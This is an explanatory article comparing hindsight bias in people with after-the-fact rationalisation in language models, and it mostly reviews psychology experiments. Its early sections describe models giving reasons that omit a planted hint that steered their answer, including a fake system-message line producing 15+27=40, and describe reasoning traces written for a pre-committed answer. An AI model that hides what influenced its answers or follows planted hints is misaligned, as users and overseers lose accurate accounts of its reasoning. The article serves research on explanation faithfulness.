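# Hindsight bias in people and after-the-fact explanation in language models: how alike they are and how to detect them

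## What are hindsight bias and after-the-fact explanation?

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to judge an event as more predictable after learning that it happened than they did, or would have, beforehand. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1970s and found it in legal judgements, medical diagnosis and everyday forecasts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, show a fault that looks related. They sometimes explain an answer with reasons that fit it but did not produce it.

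Before a match, a football fan puts the home side's chances at 50 per cent. The home side wins. When a friend asks a week later what the forecast was, the fan says in good faith that it was about 70 per cent. In a second example, a language model receives the sum 15 + 27 along with a planted line, styled as a system message, that gives the answer as 40. The model writes that 15 + 27 = 40 and does not mention the line. The arithmetic looks like a reason, but 15 + 27 is 42, so the planted line is the likelier cause of the answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) uses this sum to illustrate experiments with hints in exam questions, some as mild as a remark that a user "who is usually correct" favours option B.

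### Measuring hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama about a 60 per cent chance of winning the US presidency. After the victory in November, the voter concludes that Obama's chance in August was at least 80 per cent. Roese and Vohs count new knowledge as ordinary learning when people apply it to present and future decisions. It can become an error when people apply it to what someone could have known earlier. For example, a doctor should use today's X-ray to treat a patient, but a tumour that is plain on it does not show that a colleague should have seen the tumour on an older X-ray that looked normal.

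To demonstrate the bias, a researcher compares a person's backward-looking judgement with another judgement, ideally a foresight estimate that the person put on record before knowing the outcome. In the memory design, the same person answers before and after learning the outcome. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a participant who guesses that a standard piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then recalls her original guess as 80. Her answer has moved 30 keys towards the truth, about four fifths of the 38-key gap. Forgetting alone would not produce this shift. When researchers ask control questions whose answers the participants never learn, the misremembered guesses drift towards the truth as often as away from it.

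The hypothetical design uses separate groups. One group guesses the number of keys on a piano, and their guesses are around 50. The other group learns that the answer is 88 and then says what they would have guessed had they not known. Their answers are around 80, and the bias is the 30-key difference between the groups. This design requires simulated ignorance, because the second group has to answer as if they didn't know the number.

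The memory design can show that a particular person is wrong, because her original guess of 50 is on record. The hypothetical design can show the bias only as a gap between the groups, because nobody in the informed group made a guess before learning the outcome, and any one of them might really have said 80.

Researchers long assumed that both designs measured the same thing, but Roese and Vohs describe three levels of hindsight bias. Memory distortion is a false recollection of one's own earlier judgement ("I said it would happen"), which researchers can show only with a record of the original estimate. Inevitability is a belief about the world ("It had to happen"), which they can measure by asking people how strongly they agree that no other outcome was possible. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). Each level builds on the one below, so a fan who claims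 to have known that the home side would win will tend to think the win was inevitable, but someone can think it was inevitable without claiming to have foreseen it. A juror who made no forecast about an accident cannot misremember one, but may still be sure that the accident had to happen. Roese and Vohs conceded in 2012 that the evidence for separating the levels was sparse, but it is still worth asking which level any test of people or models measures.

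### Is hindsight bias a "frame shift"?

One could call the fan's mistake a frame shift, which means judging an earlier state of mind from present knowledge and mistaking the result for the earlier view. The phrase is not an established term in hindsight research, but several authors use similar images. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that launched the field, Fischhoff (2003) described people who could not free themselves from "the perspective of hindsight". In *Hindsight Bias*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) also write about judging events from a hindsight perspective. The closest wording is in *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news text that trigger biases in readers. It describes outcome knowledge, which is knowing how a matter turned out or which answer someone gave or should have given, as "projected backwards onto the prior state". *Fifty Years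 of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, suggests that helping people to "reconstruct past perspectives" might reduce the bias, whereas warning them about it has no discernible effect.

The image is fair if both halves of the definition hold. Someone who says that a policy's failure looks obvious now, though opinion was divided at the time, is judging from present knowledge without mistaking it for the earlier view. *BAIT* explicitly excludes such retrospectives. The shift can also be partial, as with the piano participant, who recalled 80 rather than 88. The phrase describes the error but doesn't explain what happens in memory to cause it.

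### How a language model produces and stores text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each candidate next token, which *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) expresses as a conditional probability:

P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that change during training but normally stay fixed during a conversation.

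A language model's weights store what it learned in training, including how past events turned out. Training data often contain an old news story along with later articles about the market's reaction. A model that "forecasts" a share price from a July 2020 headline may therefore be repeating what later articles reported. *HindsightBench* (2026), a test for this kind of leak, gives the example of a prompt that sets the date at September 2008 and asks for trading ideas. The model can use its knowledge of what happened next without the answer showing it.

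Knowledge of an outcome can influence a model's answer through the conversation or through the weights, and only the conversation is easy to edit. If the information is a hint in the prompt, a researcher can run a blinded copy, which is the same model in a fresh conversation without the hint. Researchers cannot do this with a person, who cannot go back to not knowing how many keys a piano has. Knowledge of the 2008 crash is harder to remove from a model because it is in the weights of every copy.

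The conversation is also a model's only record of its earlier turns. A person may remember making a forecast last week, but a model asked about an answer from three turns back works from the exact text of that answer in its input. This makes some self-reports hard to interpret. When Mehta asked models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they nearly always answered yes, but the hint was still in the conversation, where they could find it when asked.

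A model's internal activity is the numbers it computes between taking in text and producing a token. Later tokens can depend on the activity at earlier ones, but the program can recompute all of it from the same text and weights. The transcript does not show this activity, but researchers can examine it with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activity. Steering means changing the activity along a chosen direction to see whether the output changes.

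### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model can state its reasons before or after it answers. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so a reasoning trace can help produce the answer. A later explanation is the reason the model gives when someone asks about an answer it has already given. It can't have helped produce that answer, but it may still be accurate, just as a person can correctly explain why they left a party early the day before.

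A reasoning trace can also be an after-the-fact explanation even when it comes before the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has in effect settled on before it writes the trace. The trace then reads as if it led to that answer.

A stated reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that models' explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful. One reason they give is that the process that generates the answer also generates the explanation, without access to information about how the answer was produced. This argument from how models work cannot settle how often their explanations are right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supplies some evidence on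 the other side. Other models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its explanations, and for the best-performing models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion. Stated reasons therefore carry information about the model, but a reason can help predict an answer without having caused it.

### Rationalisation, confabulation and lying

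People, too, give reasons that played no part in what they did. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, sorts such cases by the purpose the reason serves. In confabulation, people try to explain themselves without having the true explanation. In the best-known example, from 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to judge identical pairs of nylon tights. The participants preferred the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for qualities such as better knitting. They did not know that position had affected their choice, so they gave the kind of reason people might well have for choosing tights.

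People rationalise to justify themselves. Jefferson imagines walking past a beggar in icy rain, seeing a friend stop to give money, and then thinking that the beggar would only have spent it on drugs. Someone can believe this justifies not giving and still admit that they walked past because it was cold and finding their wallet was a bother. More often, people give the justification as their actual reason, which makes the rationalisation a confabulation as well.

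Both are sincere, unlike lying, in which the speaker asserts something they believe to be false. Sincerity is hard to apply to a language model because there is no agreed way to establish what, if anything, a model believes about its own reasons. Defining the error by its causes is more workable. Post-hoc rationalisation in a model is then a stated reason built to fit an answer that other factors produced. This definition does not require a wish to look good, so many such cases would be closer to what Jefferson calls confabulation. AI research does not use that word consistently, either. Confabulation ordinarily means a false account of one's own reasons or past, given without intent to deceive, but *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applies the word to reasoning that states false premises to support an answer the researchers have steered the model towards.

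### Four points of comparison

Hindsight bias is an error about what someone believed before learning an outcome, whereas rationalisation is an error about what caused an answer. A person can make one error without the other. The fan might recall the 50 per cent estimate exactly but attribute it to the team's form when it came from a friend's remark. An estimate recorded before the outcome is enough to reveal the fan's hindsight bias. Detecting the model's rationalisation requires evidence about what caused its answer, such as the answer changing when the hint is removed.

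If the two errors are nonetheless alike, the likeness must lie in how they arise, which can be tested on four points. The most basic is the influence of a known result. Fischhoff's experiments showed that people who learn an outcome judge it to have been more likely than they otherwise would. For a model, the known result might be a hint, an outcome stored in its weights or its own previous answer. The test is whether changing that result changes the model's account of the earlier state.

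According to Bernstein and colleagues, most researchers think that when people can't recall an earlier judgment, they reconstruct it by working out what they must have thought. A language model has little need to reconstruct its previous answer, because it can copy that answer from the conversation. But the conversation may not contain the causes of the answer, so if a model reconstructs anything, it is most likely those causes.

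Psychologists call hindsight bias a bias partly because people are unaware of it, as Blank and colleagues point out. Fischhoff called the process "largely unconscious". Researchers can test for something comparable in models, without taking a position on consciousness, by checking whether the stated reason omits what influenced the answer and whether a direct question then produces an accurate report.

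The last of the four points is self-protection. Fischhoff remarked that it is flattering to believe one would have known all along. But motives can also reduce the bias, since a person who made a bad decision may prefer to think that nobody could have seen the result coming. Blank and colleagues describe motivational explanations as a supplement to the cognitive ones. A mismatch between people and language models would weaken the comparison less here than on the other three points, because people also show hindsight bias about the number of keys on a piano, where they have very little to protect.

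## How does learning an outcome change what people think they believed?

For the experiments that launched hindsight research, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to war on the plains, and their troops suffered in the heat and cold of the mountains. One group of students read nothing more. Four other groups read an extra sentence giving the result of the war. Each group got a different result, so three of the four results were false. Fischhoff asked everyone to judge the probabilities from the information in the passage. These were the average estimates, in per cent,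 for one set of 100 students:

| Result of the war | Estimate by students who read no result | Estimate by students told this result | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 23.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 17.1 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 15.7 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 14.7 |

Fischhoff found that students who believed a result had happened rated it as more likely than other students did. This held in all 24 comparisons, which covered the Gurkha war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. The estimates rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points. They rose for false results too, so the students can't simply have spotted clues to the real ending.

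Fischhoff also expressed the effect as a change in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For the British victory, the calculation is:

(0.572 / 0.428) ÷ (0.338 / 0.662) ≈ 2.6

Reading that the British won multiplied the odds people gave to a British victory by about 2.6. The average multiplier across all 24 comparisons was just under 2, and multipliers tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

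The result also changed which facts seemed to matter. On a seven-point scale, students who read no result rated the relevance of the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 4.28. Students who thought the British had won, which makes the officers' new caution look like a turning point, rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

### Did the students notice?

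Fischhoff conceded that someone who hears of a Gurkha victory may have learned something real about wars of that kind, which could justify a higher estimate. His second experiment therefore asked eighty new students to read the accounts with a result attached and answer as if they hadn't seen it. If they had noticed the influence of the result and been able to subtract it, their estimates should have matched those of the uninformed group. Instead, they rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher on average. That is slightly less than the 10.8 points in the first experiment, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

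In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Students who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their estimates than students who didn't. Fischhoff suggested that knowing what happened may help people know where to look for reasons.

His conclusion about awareness left open whether people don't notice that the outcome has influenced them, or notice but can't undo its influence. Telling people to ignore the outcome would fail in both cases, so these experiments could not distinguish between them.

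None of these students had made a forecast beforehand, so they had none to misremember. Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth therefore tested how people remember their own forecasts, using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, they asked students to estimate the probability of events such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same students to recall their estimates. The students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

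Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, attributes the bias to people's failure to realise how much an event has changed their view of the world. The bias can make people overconfident, because those who remember few surprises have little reason to question their judgement. They may then be even more surprised by future events.

### Does the finding replicate?

FORRT's replication atlas, an online record of repeated studies, lists one successful and two failed attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear bias, with an average effect of d = 0.60. Here, d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

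Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between the informed and uninformed groups, and an exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of d = 0.12. The atlas also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). Both replications added a test of depressive symptoms and describe their null result in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent.

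It isn't clear why the results differ so much. The effect was inconsistent even in 1975, when three of the four groups that read about the Gurkha war in Fischhoff's second experiment showed almost no bias or a slight reversal. He attributed this to sampling error. A 2004 meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias by Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.39. The failed replications are a reason to doubt that any given story will produce the bias in people who merely imagine not knowing its ending, but they are weaker evidence about the memory design.

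### Failed recollection and biased reconstruction

Learning the right answer could distort a person's memory of their earlier answer in two ways. It might make the earlier answer harder to retrieve, and it might bias how they reconstruct it when retrieval fails. Erdfelder and Buchner separated these two effects in 1998. In the majority view that Bernstein and colleagues describe, reconstruction produces the bias, and failed retrieval only makes reconstruction necessary.

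A simplified formula shows how the two combine. If r is the share of people who retrieve their original answer exactly, and s is the average shift among those who have to reconstruct it, then:

average shift = (1 − r) × s

In the piano example, suppose that half of the participants would normally retrieve their guess, that hearing the answer lowers this to 40 per cent, and that those who cannot retrieve it shift by 30 keys. The average shift is then 0.6 × 30 = 18 keys. If the answer had not affected retrieval, the average would have been 0.5 × 30 = 15 keys. Poorer retrieval therefore accounts for 3 of the 18 keys in this invented case, and it would have had no effect without the biased reconstruction.

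Erdfelder, Brandt and Bröder used a formal model to separate effects on recall from effects on reconstruction in real data. They found that learning the correct answer does make people less likely to recall their own. Roese and Vohs judge that this matters less than what happens when people reconstruct their answer. The correct answer may impair recall by overwriting the original in memory, or by making it harder to reach while leaving it intact.

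### How a reconstruction goes wrong

Anchoring is the simplest explanation for why people who reconstruct an earlier guess place it too close to the true answer. For example, someone guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres tall and then learns that it is 324. When asked for the original guess, the person starts from 324, adjusts downwards, stops too soon and says 200.

In 2003, Pohl, Eisenhauer and Hardt developed a more detailed account called SARA (selective activation and reconstructive anchoring), which explains the anchor's pull by what comes to mind. When first asked the question, a person draws on what they know about the tower, such as a photograph or a comparison with a familiar building. Hearing "324 metres" strengthens the links to whatever fits a tall tower, perhaps the fact that it was once the tallest structure in the world. When the person later tries to reconstruct the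 guess, they also search their memory with the figure in mind, so facts that fit it come up more easily. An estimate based on this skewed sample will be too high, even if the person is honestly trying to recall the original guess.

An experiment by Yopchick and Kim supports this emphasis on content. They described a fictional battle and told some participants who had won. These participants showed hindsight bias if they had read a fact relevant to the victory, such as that the winners had better discipline, but not if they had read an irrelevant one, such as that the winners began by marching west. When the better-disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and participants thought that someone who didn't know the outcome would have found it less likely than the alternative. Anchoring on the outcome alone would not produce this reversal. SARA can account for it because a fact about discipline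 brings to mind other reasons why the disciplined side should win.

In 2000, Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed RAFT (reconstruction after feedback with take the best), an account of hindsight bias in choices between two options. To choose by "take the best", a person goes through the available cues from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first one that favours either option. On this account, people who can't retrieve an earlier choice go through the cues again, but feedback may have changed the cues by then.

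Suppose someone is asked whether Hamburg or Heidelberg is the larger city. She thinks a major football club is the best sign of a large city, but she isn't sure whether either place has one. She then considers whether each has a well-known university. She has heard of Heidelberg's but not Hamburg's, so she answers Heidelberg. Then she learns that Hamburg is larger. Since large cities tend to have major clubs, she now thinks Hamburg probably has one. A week later she can't remember her answer, so she works it out again. The football cue now favours Hamburg, so she reports that Hamburg was her original answer. She still believes the same things about the universities, but she stops before considering them.

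The feedback filled a gap in her knowledge, and she then reached a different answer by the same method of reasoning, rather than by simply repeating the feedback. If she had known for certain from the start that neither city had a major club, there would have been no gap to fill, and she would probably have reconstructed her original answer. Hoffrage and colleagues consider this updating useful because it keeps knowledge current, and they regard the bias as a side effect.

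### Making sense of what happened

SARA and RAFT mainly explain distorted memories. They explain less well why a juror who made no forecast can feel sure that an accident had to happen. Causal model theory, which Blank and Nestler set out in 2007, addresses this sense of inevitability. According to the theory, someone surprised by an outcome searches the preceding events for causes and links them to the outcome, while playing down evidence against it. Once the explanation seems coherent, the outcome seems to have been likely from the start. The ratings in Fischhoff's Gurkha study fit this account, since participants rated the same fact as more or less relevant depending on which outcome they were given.

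If people look for a cause and can't find one, they stay surprised, and the bias may disappear or reverse. Calvillo and Gomes showed people traffic animations, some of which ended in a crash, and asked them when somebody watching for the first time would see the crash coming. Viewers who knew the ending thought newcomers would foresee moderately surprising crashes sooner than they did, and very surprising crashes later than they did. Unsurprising crashes produced no bias.

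Building an explanation for a known outcome seems to take effort. Nestler, Blank and von Collani had people keep a number in mind during a hindsight task. The bias appeared when the number had two digits but not when it had eight, which counts against the idea that the bias is always automatic. Participants rehearsed the number both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their own, so the result doesn't show which step the longer number disrupted.

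### Is the bias a by-product of learning?

If people reconstruct old answers from updated knowledge, then any fact that improves their knowledge of a subject should shift their memory of earlier answers about it. In *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) tested this with the populations of countries. Participants estimated populations, saw some real figures, tried to recall their estimates and then estimated the populations of new countries. In the first experiment, participants showed hindsight bias and also made better estimates for the new countries, but the real figures might have caused the two effects separately.

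The second experiment therefore varied what people saw. One group saw figures only for countries they had not yet judged, but their recollections of their original estimates still moved towards the truth. Another group saw the correct populations of the original countries, labelled as something unrelated, such as film budgets. Their recollections did not shift and their new estimates did not improve, which suggests that seeing a number is not enough to shift a memory towards it.

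Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, repeated this experiment with 300 people and a more familiar subject, the sugar content of food. Information about other foods again produced the bias, but irrelevant figures presented as the longitudes of European cities did not.

Kreis (2025) points out in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation* that in both studies, people's recollections were further from the truth than their estimates for new items. If recalling an old estimate were just making a new one, as in the simplest version of the theory, the two should have been equally accurate. Kreis suggests that people may also take into account how accurate they think they were before. Some people probably just remembered their original answer.

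Kreis and colleagues take these results as a challenge to the view that hindsight bias is a cognitive error. People benefit from updating what they know about sugar. But they still make an error, the frame shift, when they report the updated estimate as the one they gave earlier.

### Misremembering decisions from minutes ago

Most hindsight experiments ask people to recall a number or a probability. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, in *I would not have done that* (2026), tested memory for simple decisions in three online games, with 500 people in the analysis. In the first game, 300 players had to find the hidden black squares in a grid of 36 and lost a point for every white square they touched. After four rounds, the researchers unexpectedly showed them the first grid again, with the black squares visible, and offered up to two dollars for repeating their original guesses in the same order.

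The players touched 13.78 white squares on average in the first round, but only 8.61 when they tried to repeat it, typically only two minutes and 13 seconds later. A separate group of 49 people, who were asked to state how many white squares they had touched, also gave too low a number, averaging 7.29 when the true average was 12.49, so the players weren't just hurrying to finish.

Sawa and colleagues had expected new knowledge to cause the distortion. For half the players, every grid after the first was symmetrical, and these players did better in the later rounds. If they had projected the pattern back onto the first round, they should have remembered fewer mistakes there than the other players. Instead, they remembered about as many, with 8.33 misses against 8.89, a difference well within chance. The players were partly aware of the distortion. Sixty per cent said they had touched fewer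 white squares in the memory round than in the original, but those who thought the two numbers were equal had actually touched about five fewer.

A player who forgot some guesses would also touch fewer white squares in the memory round, so the first game could not distinguish selective memory from general forgetting. The second game avoided this problem by requiring the same number of choices each time. On each of 60 turns, 100 players chose one of three boxes, each labelled with a word and the number of items inside. One box held gems and two held stones. Then they saw the same boxes again and tried to repeat their choices. They succeeded on 70 per cent of the turns where they had found gems and 63 per cent of the turns where they had found stones. A player choosing at random would have scored 33 per cent.

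This game also had a hidden rule that one of the three positions never held gems. Players gradually learned to avoid that position. But when they reconstructed their choices, they avoided it almost from the first turn, as if they had known the rule before they could have learned it. This distortion had not appeared in the first game.

When players misremembered their choices, they seem to have remembered choices that would have made sense. Sawa and colleagues looked at turns on which a player had found gems but later picked one of the other two boxes. Players picked the position that never held gems only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. When they misremembered a choice, they also picked the remaining box with the higher number about 65 per cent of the time. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people may work out what they decided by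 deciding again. This would work well when their way of deciding has stayed the same, but would mislead them when they have learned something since.

### Is the distortion deliberate?

One explanation for the second game's result is that players who couldn't remember a choice knowingly picked whatever now looked right. The third game tested this with another 100 people and 50 turns. Before the memory task, the researchers told players the hidden rule, and during the task they marked in green the box that had held the gems. If players were deliberately choosing the right answer, this would make it easier, so the distortion should grow. But if the gem box felt familiar because players had seen it in the earlier feedback, and they mistook that feeling for a memory of choosing it, the green mark should reduce the distortion by giving them another explanation for the familiarity, which they could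 then discount.

The distortion did not grow. Players remembered 69 per cent of their correct choices and 62 per cent of their wrong ones, much as before. Their reconstructions now included their early mistakes about the hidden rule, and Sawa and colleagues found no significant difference between how players had learned to avoid the empty position and how they remembered learning it. The researchers read this as a sign that the distortion arises unconsciously and that players could partly correct for it once they had the information.

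The result is good evidence against deliberate cheating, but weaker evidence for an unconscious process. If the green mark had helped players correct for false familiarity, the advantage for correct choices might have shrunk, but it did not shrink significantly. Sawa and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the improvement on the hidden rule, which is that with the gems in plain view, players could no longer infer their past choice from the box they would choose now.

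The players' confidence ratings provide evidence that doesn't depend on this argument. Players were more confident when they remembered correctly than when they didn't, so they had some sense of how good their memory was. But among the choices they recalled correctly, they were more confident about those that had won gems.

### Can people recover the earlier view?

An experiment at Heidelberg University challenges the idea that learning an outcome overwrites what people believed before. Ninety participants judged scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical treatment would make a hurricane stronger or weaker. For one scenario, they gave an estimate without knowing the outcome, then answered again with the outcome on the screen and instructions to ignore it. Their estimate for the actual outcome rose from about 50 to 63 per cent, the ordinary hindsight effect. For another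 scenario, the researchers reversed the order. Participants saw the outcome from the start and gave it 59 per cent. When the researchers removed the sentence stating the outcome and asked again, the estimate fell to 49 per cent, although participants had read the outcome only moments before.

The researchers attribute this to the rules of conversation. An experimenter who displays an outcome prominently seems to want participants to use it, even while telling them not to. When the sentence showing the outcome disappears, participants infer that they should now give a different answer. On this view, what looks like damaged memory is partly a response to how the task presents the outcome.

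The experiment suggests that learning an outcome doesn't always destroy the ability to give an unbiased estimate. It doesn't show that people recovered an earlier view, because those who saw the outcome first had never formed one. There were only two possible outcomes, and people who didn't know which had occurred gave an average estimate of almost exactly 50 per cent, so anyone who gave up and answered 50 per cent would also have looked unbiased. The researchers had also explained hindsight bias to the participants beforehand. By contrast, the players in the gem game had made real choices and were earning points for repeating them accurately, yet their memories were still distorted.

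Two weeks later, 64 of the Heidelberg participants judged the scenarios again without seeing the outcomes. Their answers stayed close to their last ones. People whose last answer had been biased now gave the actual outcome a probability of 63 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those whose last answer had been unbiased. A lasting memory had therefore formed, and it seems to have depended on what people had said as well as on what they knew. People who said they remembered their earlier responses exactly were not protected from the bias, and gave the actual outcome a higher probability than those who only recognised the scenario.

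Bernstein and colleagues also note that hindsight bias disappears when researchers discredit the answer people have learned, which is further evidence against overwriting. If the answer had erased the original judgement, discrediting it should not have restored that judgement. It is more likely that the earlier judgement, or at least the material for rebuilding it, often survives but newer knowledge takes precedence. People's own reports are a poor guide to whether this has happened, because people in these studies sometimes knew that their memory was unreliable but were bad at telling which answers the outcome had influenced.

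### What reduces the bias?

Since warnings do little to reduce hindsight bias, researchers have tried to change how people think about the outcome. The best-supported method is to "consider the opposite" by explaining how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses and learned which one was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, though some bias remained. According to Roese and Vohs, the method works because it reminds people of evidence they neglected after learning the outcome, and because it weakens the impression that only one chain of causes was possible.

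Asking people to imagine other outcomes can backfire. People who have to think of ten ways things might have gone differently find it hard, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend no more than two or three alternatives. Imagining that a tennis player might have won makes her defeat look less inevitable. But imagining that she would have won if she had trained harder also gives people a neat explanation of why she lost, which can strengthen the bias.

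Experience is a less reliable safeguard. Experts might make better forecasts and remember them better, which would leave them less to reconstruct. A 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a larger one in 2004, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relationship between expertise and bias. Experts who want to know later what they thought about an event are better off writing down their estimate before it happens.

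## Does hindsight bias protect self-esteem?

Anchoring, updated knowledge and the search for causes can produce hindsight bias even in people who have no stake in the outcome. But people often have a stake, and hindsight can flatter or excuse them. If an investor buys a share and its price doubles, she can take credit for good judgement by saying "I knew it". If the price collapses, she can avoid blame by saying that nobody could have seen it coming. Roese and Vohs connect such claims with a general tendency to take credit for success and blame others for failure.

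The best argument for this motivational account is that it can explain why people who know the same facts about an event disagree about how predictable it was. If hindsight bias came only from learning the outcome, the investor and a bystander with the same information should find the collapse about equally predictable.

Protecting self-esteem can increase hindsight bias when people claim credit and reduce it when they avoid blame. Bad outcomes can also increase the bias. For example, supporters of a defeated candidate may find it comforting to think that he never had a chance, which makes the defeat seem more predictable. Self-esteem therefore explains little unless we can specify in advance when to expect each effect.

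### Bad outcomes that reduce the bias

Mark and Mellor (1991), in *Effect of self-relevance of an event on hindsight bias*, asked people how foreseeable a round of layoffs had been. Workers who had lost their jobs rated the layoffs least foreseeable, workers who had kept theirs gave higher ratings, and other members of the community gave the highest. This fits blame avoidance, since a worker who could have seen the layoffs coming might have looked for another job in time. But everyone gave their ratings after the layoffs, so the results don't show which group misjudged how foreseeable they had been. Mark and Mellor also mention an explanation that doesn't involve motives. Laid-off workers may remember being shocked by the news, which is good evidence that they weren't expecting it.

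Surprise may be enough to reverse the bias. Mazursky and Ofir (1990) found in *I could never have expected it to happen* that people sometimes say they did not expect a surprising event and recall their predictions accordingly.

Unlike a layoff, an experiment can give everyone the same information. Mark, Boburka and colleagues (2003), in *I couldn't have seen it coming*, used a stock-market game in which one of two players picked a hypothetical stock. When the stock made an extreme loss, that player called the result less foreseeable than the opponent or an observer did. The three did not differ after any other kind of result. The players who picked the stock therefore avoided blame for an extreme loss but did not claim special foresight when it did well, which supports only half of the motivational account.

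Louie found some support for both halves. In a 1999 study of stock-market decisions, people judged bad outcomes of their own choices to be less foreseeable than good ones. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) describes another experiment, by Louie and colleagues, on competing teams of MBA students. The students showed hindsight bias about their own successes and their rivals' failures, but not about their own failures or their rivals' successes.

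Pezzo and Beckstead (2008), in *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes*, asked 153 students to estimate how likely 30 events were to happen to them over the next two months, and later to recall their estimates. Hindsight bias for events that happened was smaller when the event was bad, but for events that did not happen, it made no difference whether they would have been good or bad. This limits what we can conclude about self-protection from the result, because missing out on something good can also be a disappointment.

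### Disappointments that increase the bias

In *I never had a chance*, Tykocinski (2001) proposed that people cope with a disappointment by lowering their estimate of how likely a better result had been, which is called retroactive pessimism. In one of her studies, participants imagined a disappointing outcome and then judged how likely a better one had been. In another, participants rated the candidates' chances before and after Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, which Benjamin Netanyahu lost. Roese and Vohs report that his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his victorious opponents.

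Wann, Grieve and colleagues (2008), in *Use of Retroactive Pessimism as a Method of Coping with Identity Threat*, found a similar pattern among 136 students at two universities whose basketball teams were rivals. Before the game, the students rated each team's chances from 1 (almost zero) to 9 (very high). A few days after it, they rated what the chances had in fact been:

| Who gave the rating | Team rated | Before the game | After the game | Change |
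|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team's supporters | Winner | 5.57 | 5.96 | +0.39 |
| Winning team's supporters | Loser | 5.17 | 4.57 | −0.60 |
| Losing team's supporters | Winner | 4.31 | 5.63 | +1.32 |
| Losing team's supporters | Loser | 6.21 | 5.02 | −1.19 |

The losing team's supporters changed their ratings more, and those who felt most disappointed changed them most. Supporters who identified strongly with the losing team also changed their ratings of the winner more. However, the losing team's supporters had been more wrong at first, so they had further to move. After the game, they still rated their team's chances near the middle of the scale and higher than the winning team's supporters did, which is some way from believing that their team never had a chance. Ordinary learning from the game could explain much of the change, since someone who expects to win learns more from a defeat.

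The losing side also showed more hindsight bias after the 2020 US presidential election. Kara-Yakoubian and Spaniol (2024), in *Emotional aftermath of the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, asked 272 people before the election to predict how the candidates would split the 538 electoral votes, and about three weeks later asked them to recall their predictions. On average, the predictions Republicans recalled for Joe Biden were 11.9 votes closer to his actual total than their original ones, while those Democrats recalled were 1.4 votes further away. But the two groups did not differ in their bias about Donald Trump's total, which is puzzling because almost every vote Biden won was one Trump lost. The researchers suggest that this was because the news concentrated on the winner's count. They could not tell whether the Republicans were protecting their self-esteem or just remembered their predictions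 less well.

Li and colleagues studied football players, who had more control over the result than voters or spectators. An hour before a match between two Korean university teams, all 84 squad members predicted that their own side would win and said how confident they were. The match ended 1–0 after a late penalty. Four days later, the 18 members of the losing squad who had played recalled an average confidence of 65.0 per cent, but they had given 68.3 per cent before the match. The shift was not significant among their teammates who hadn't played, or among either the players or the non-players on the winning side.

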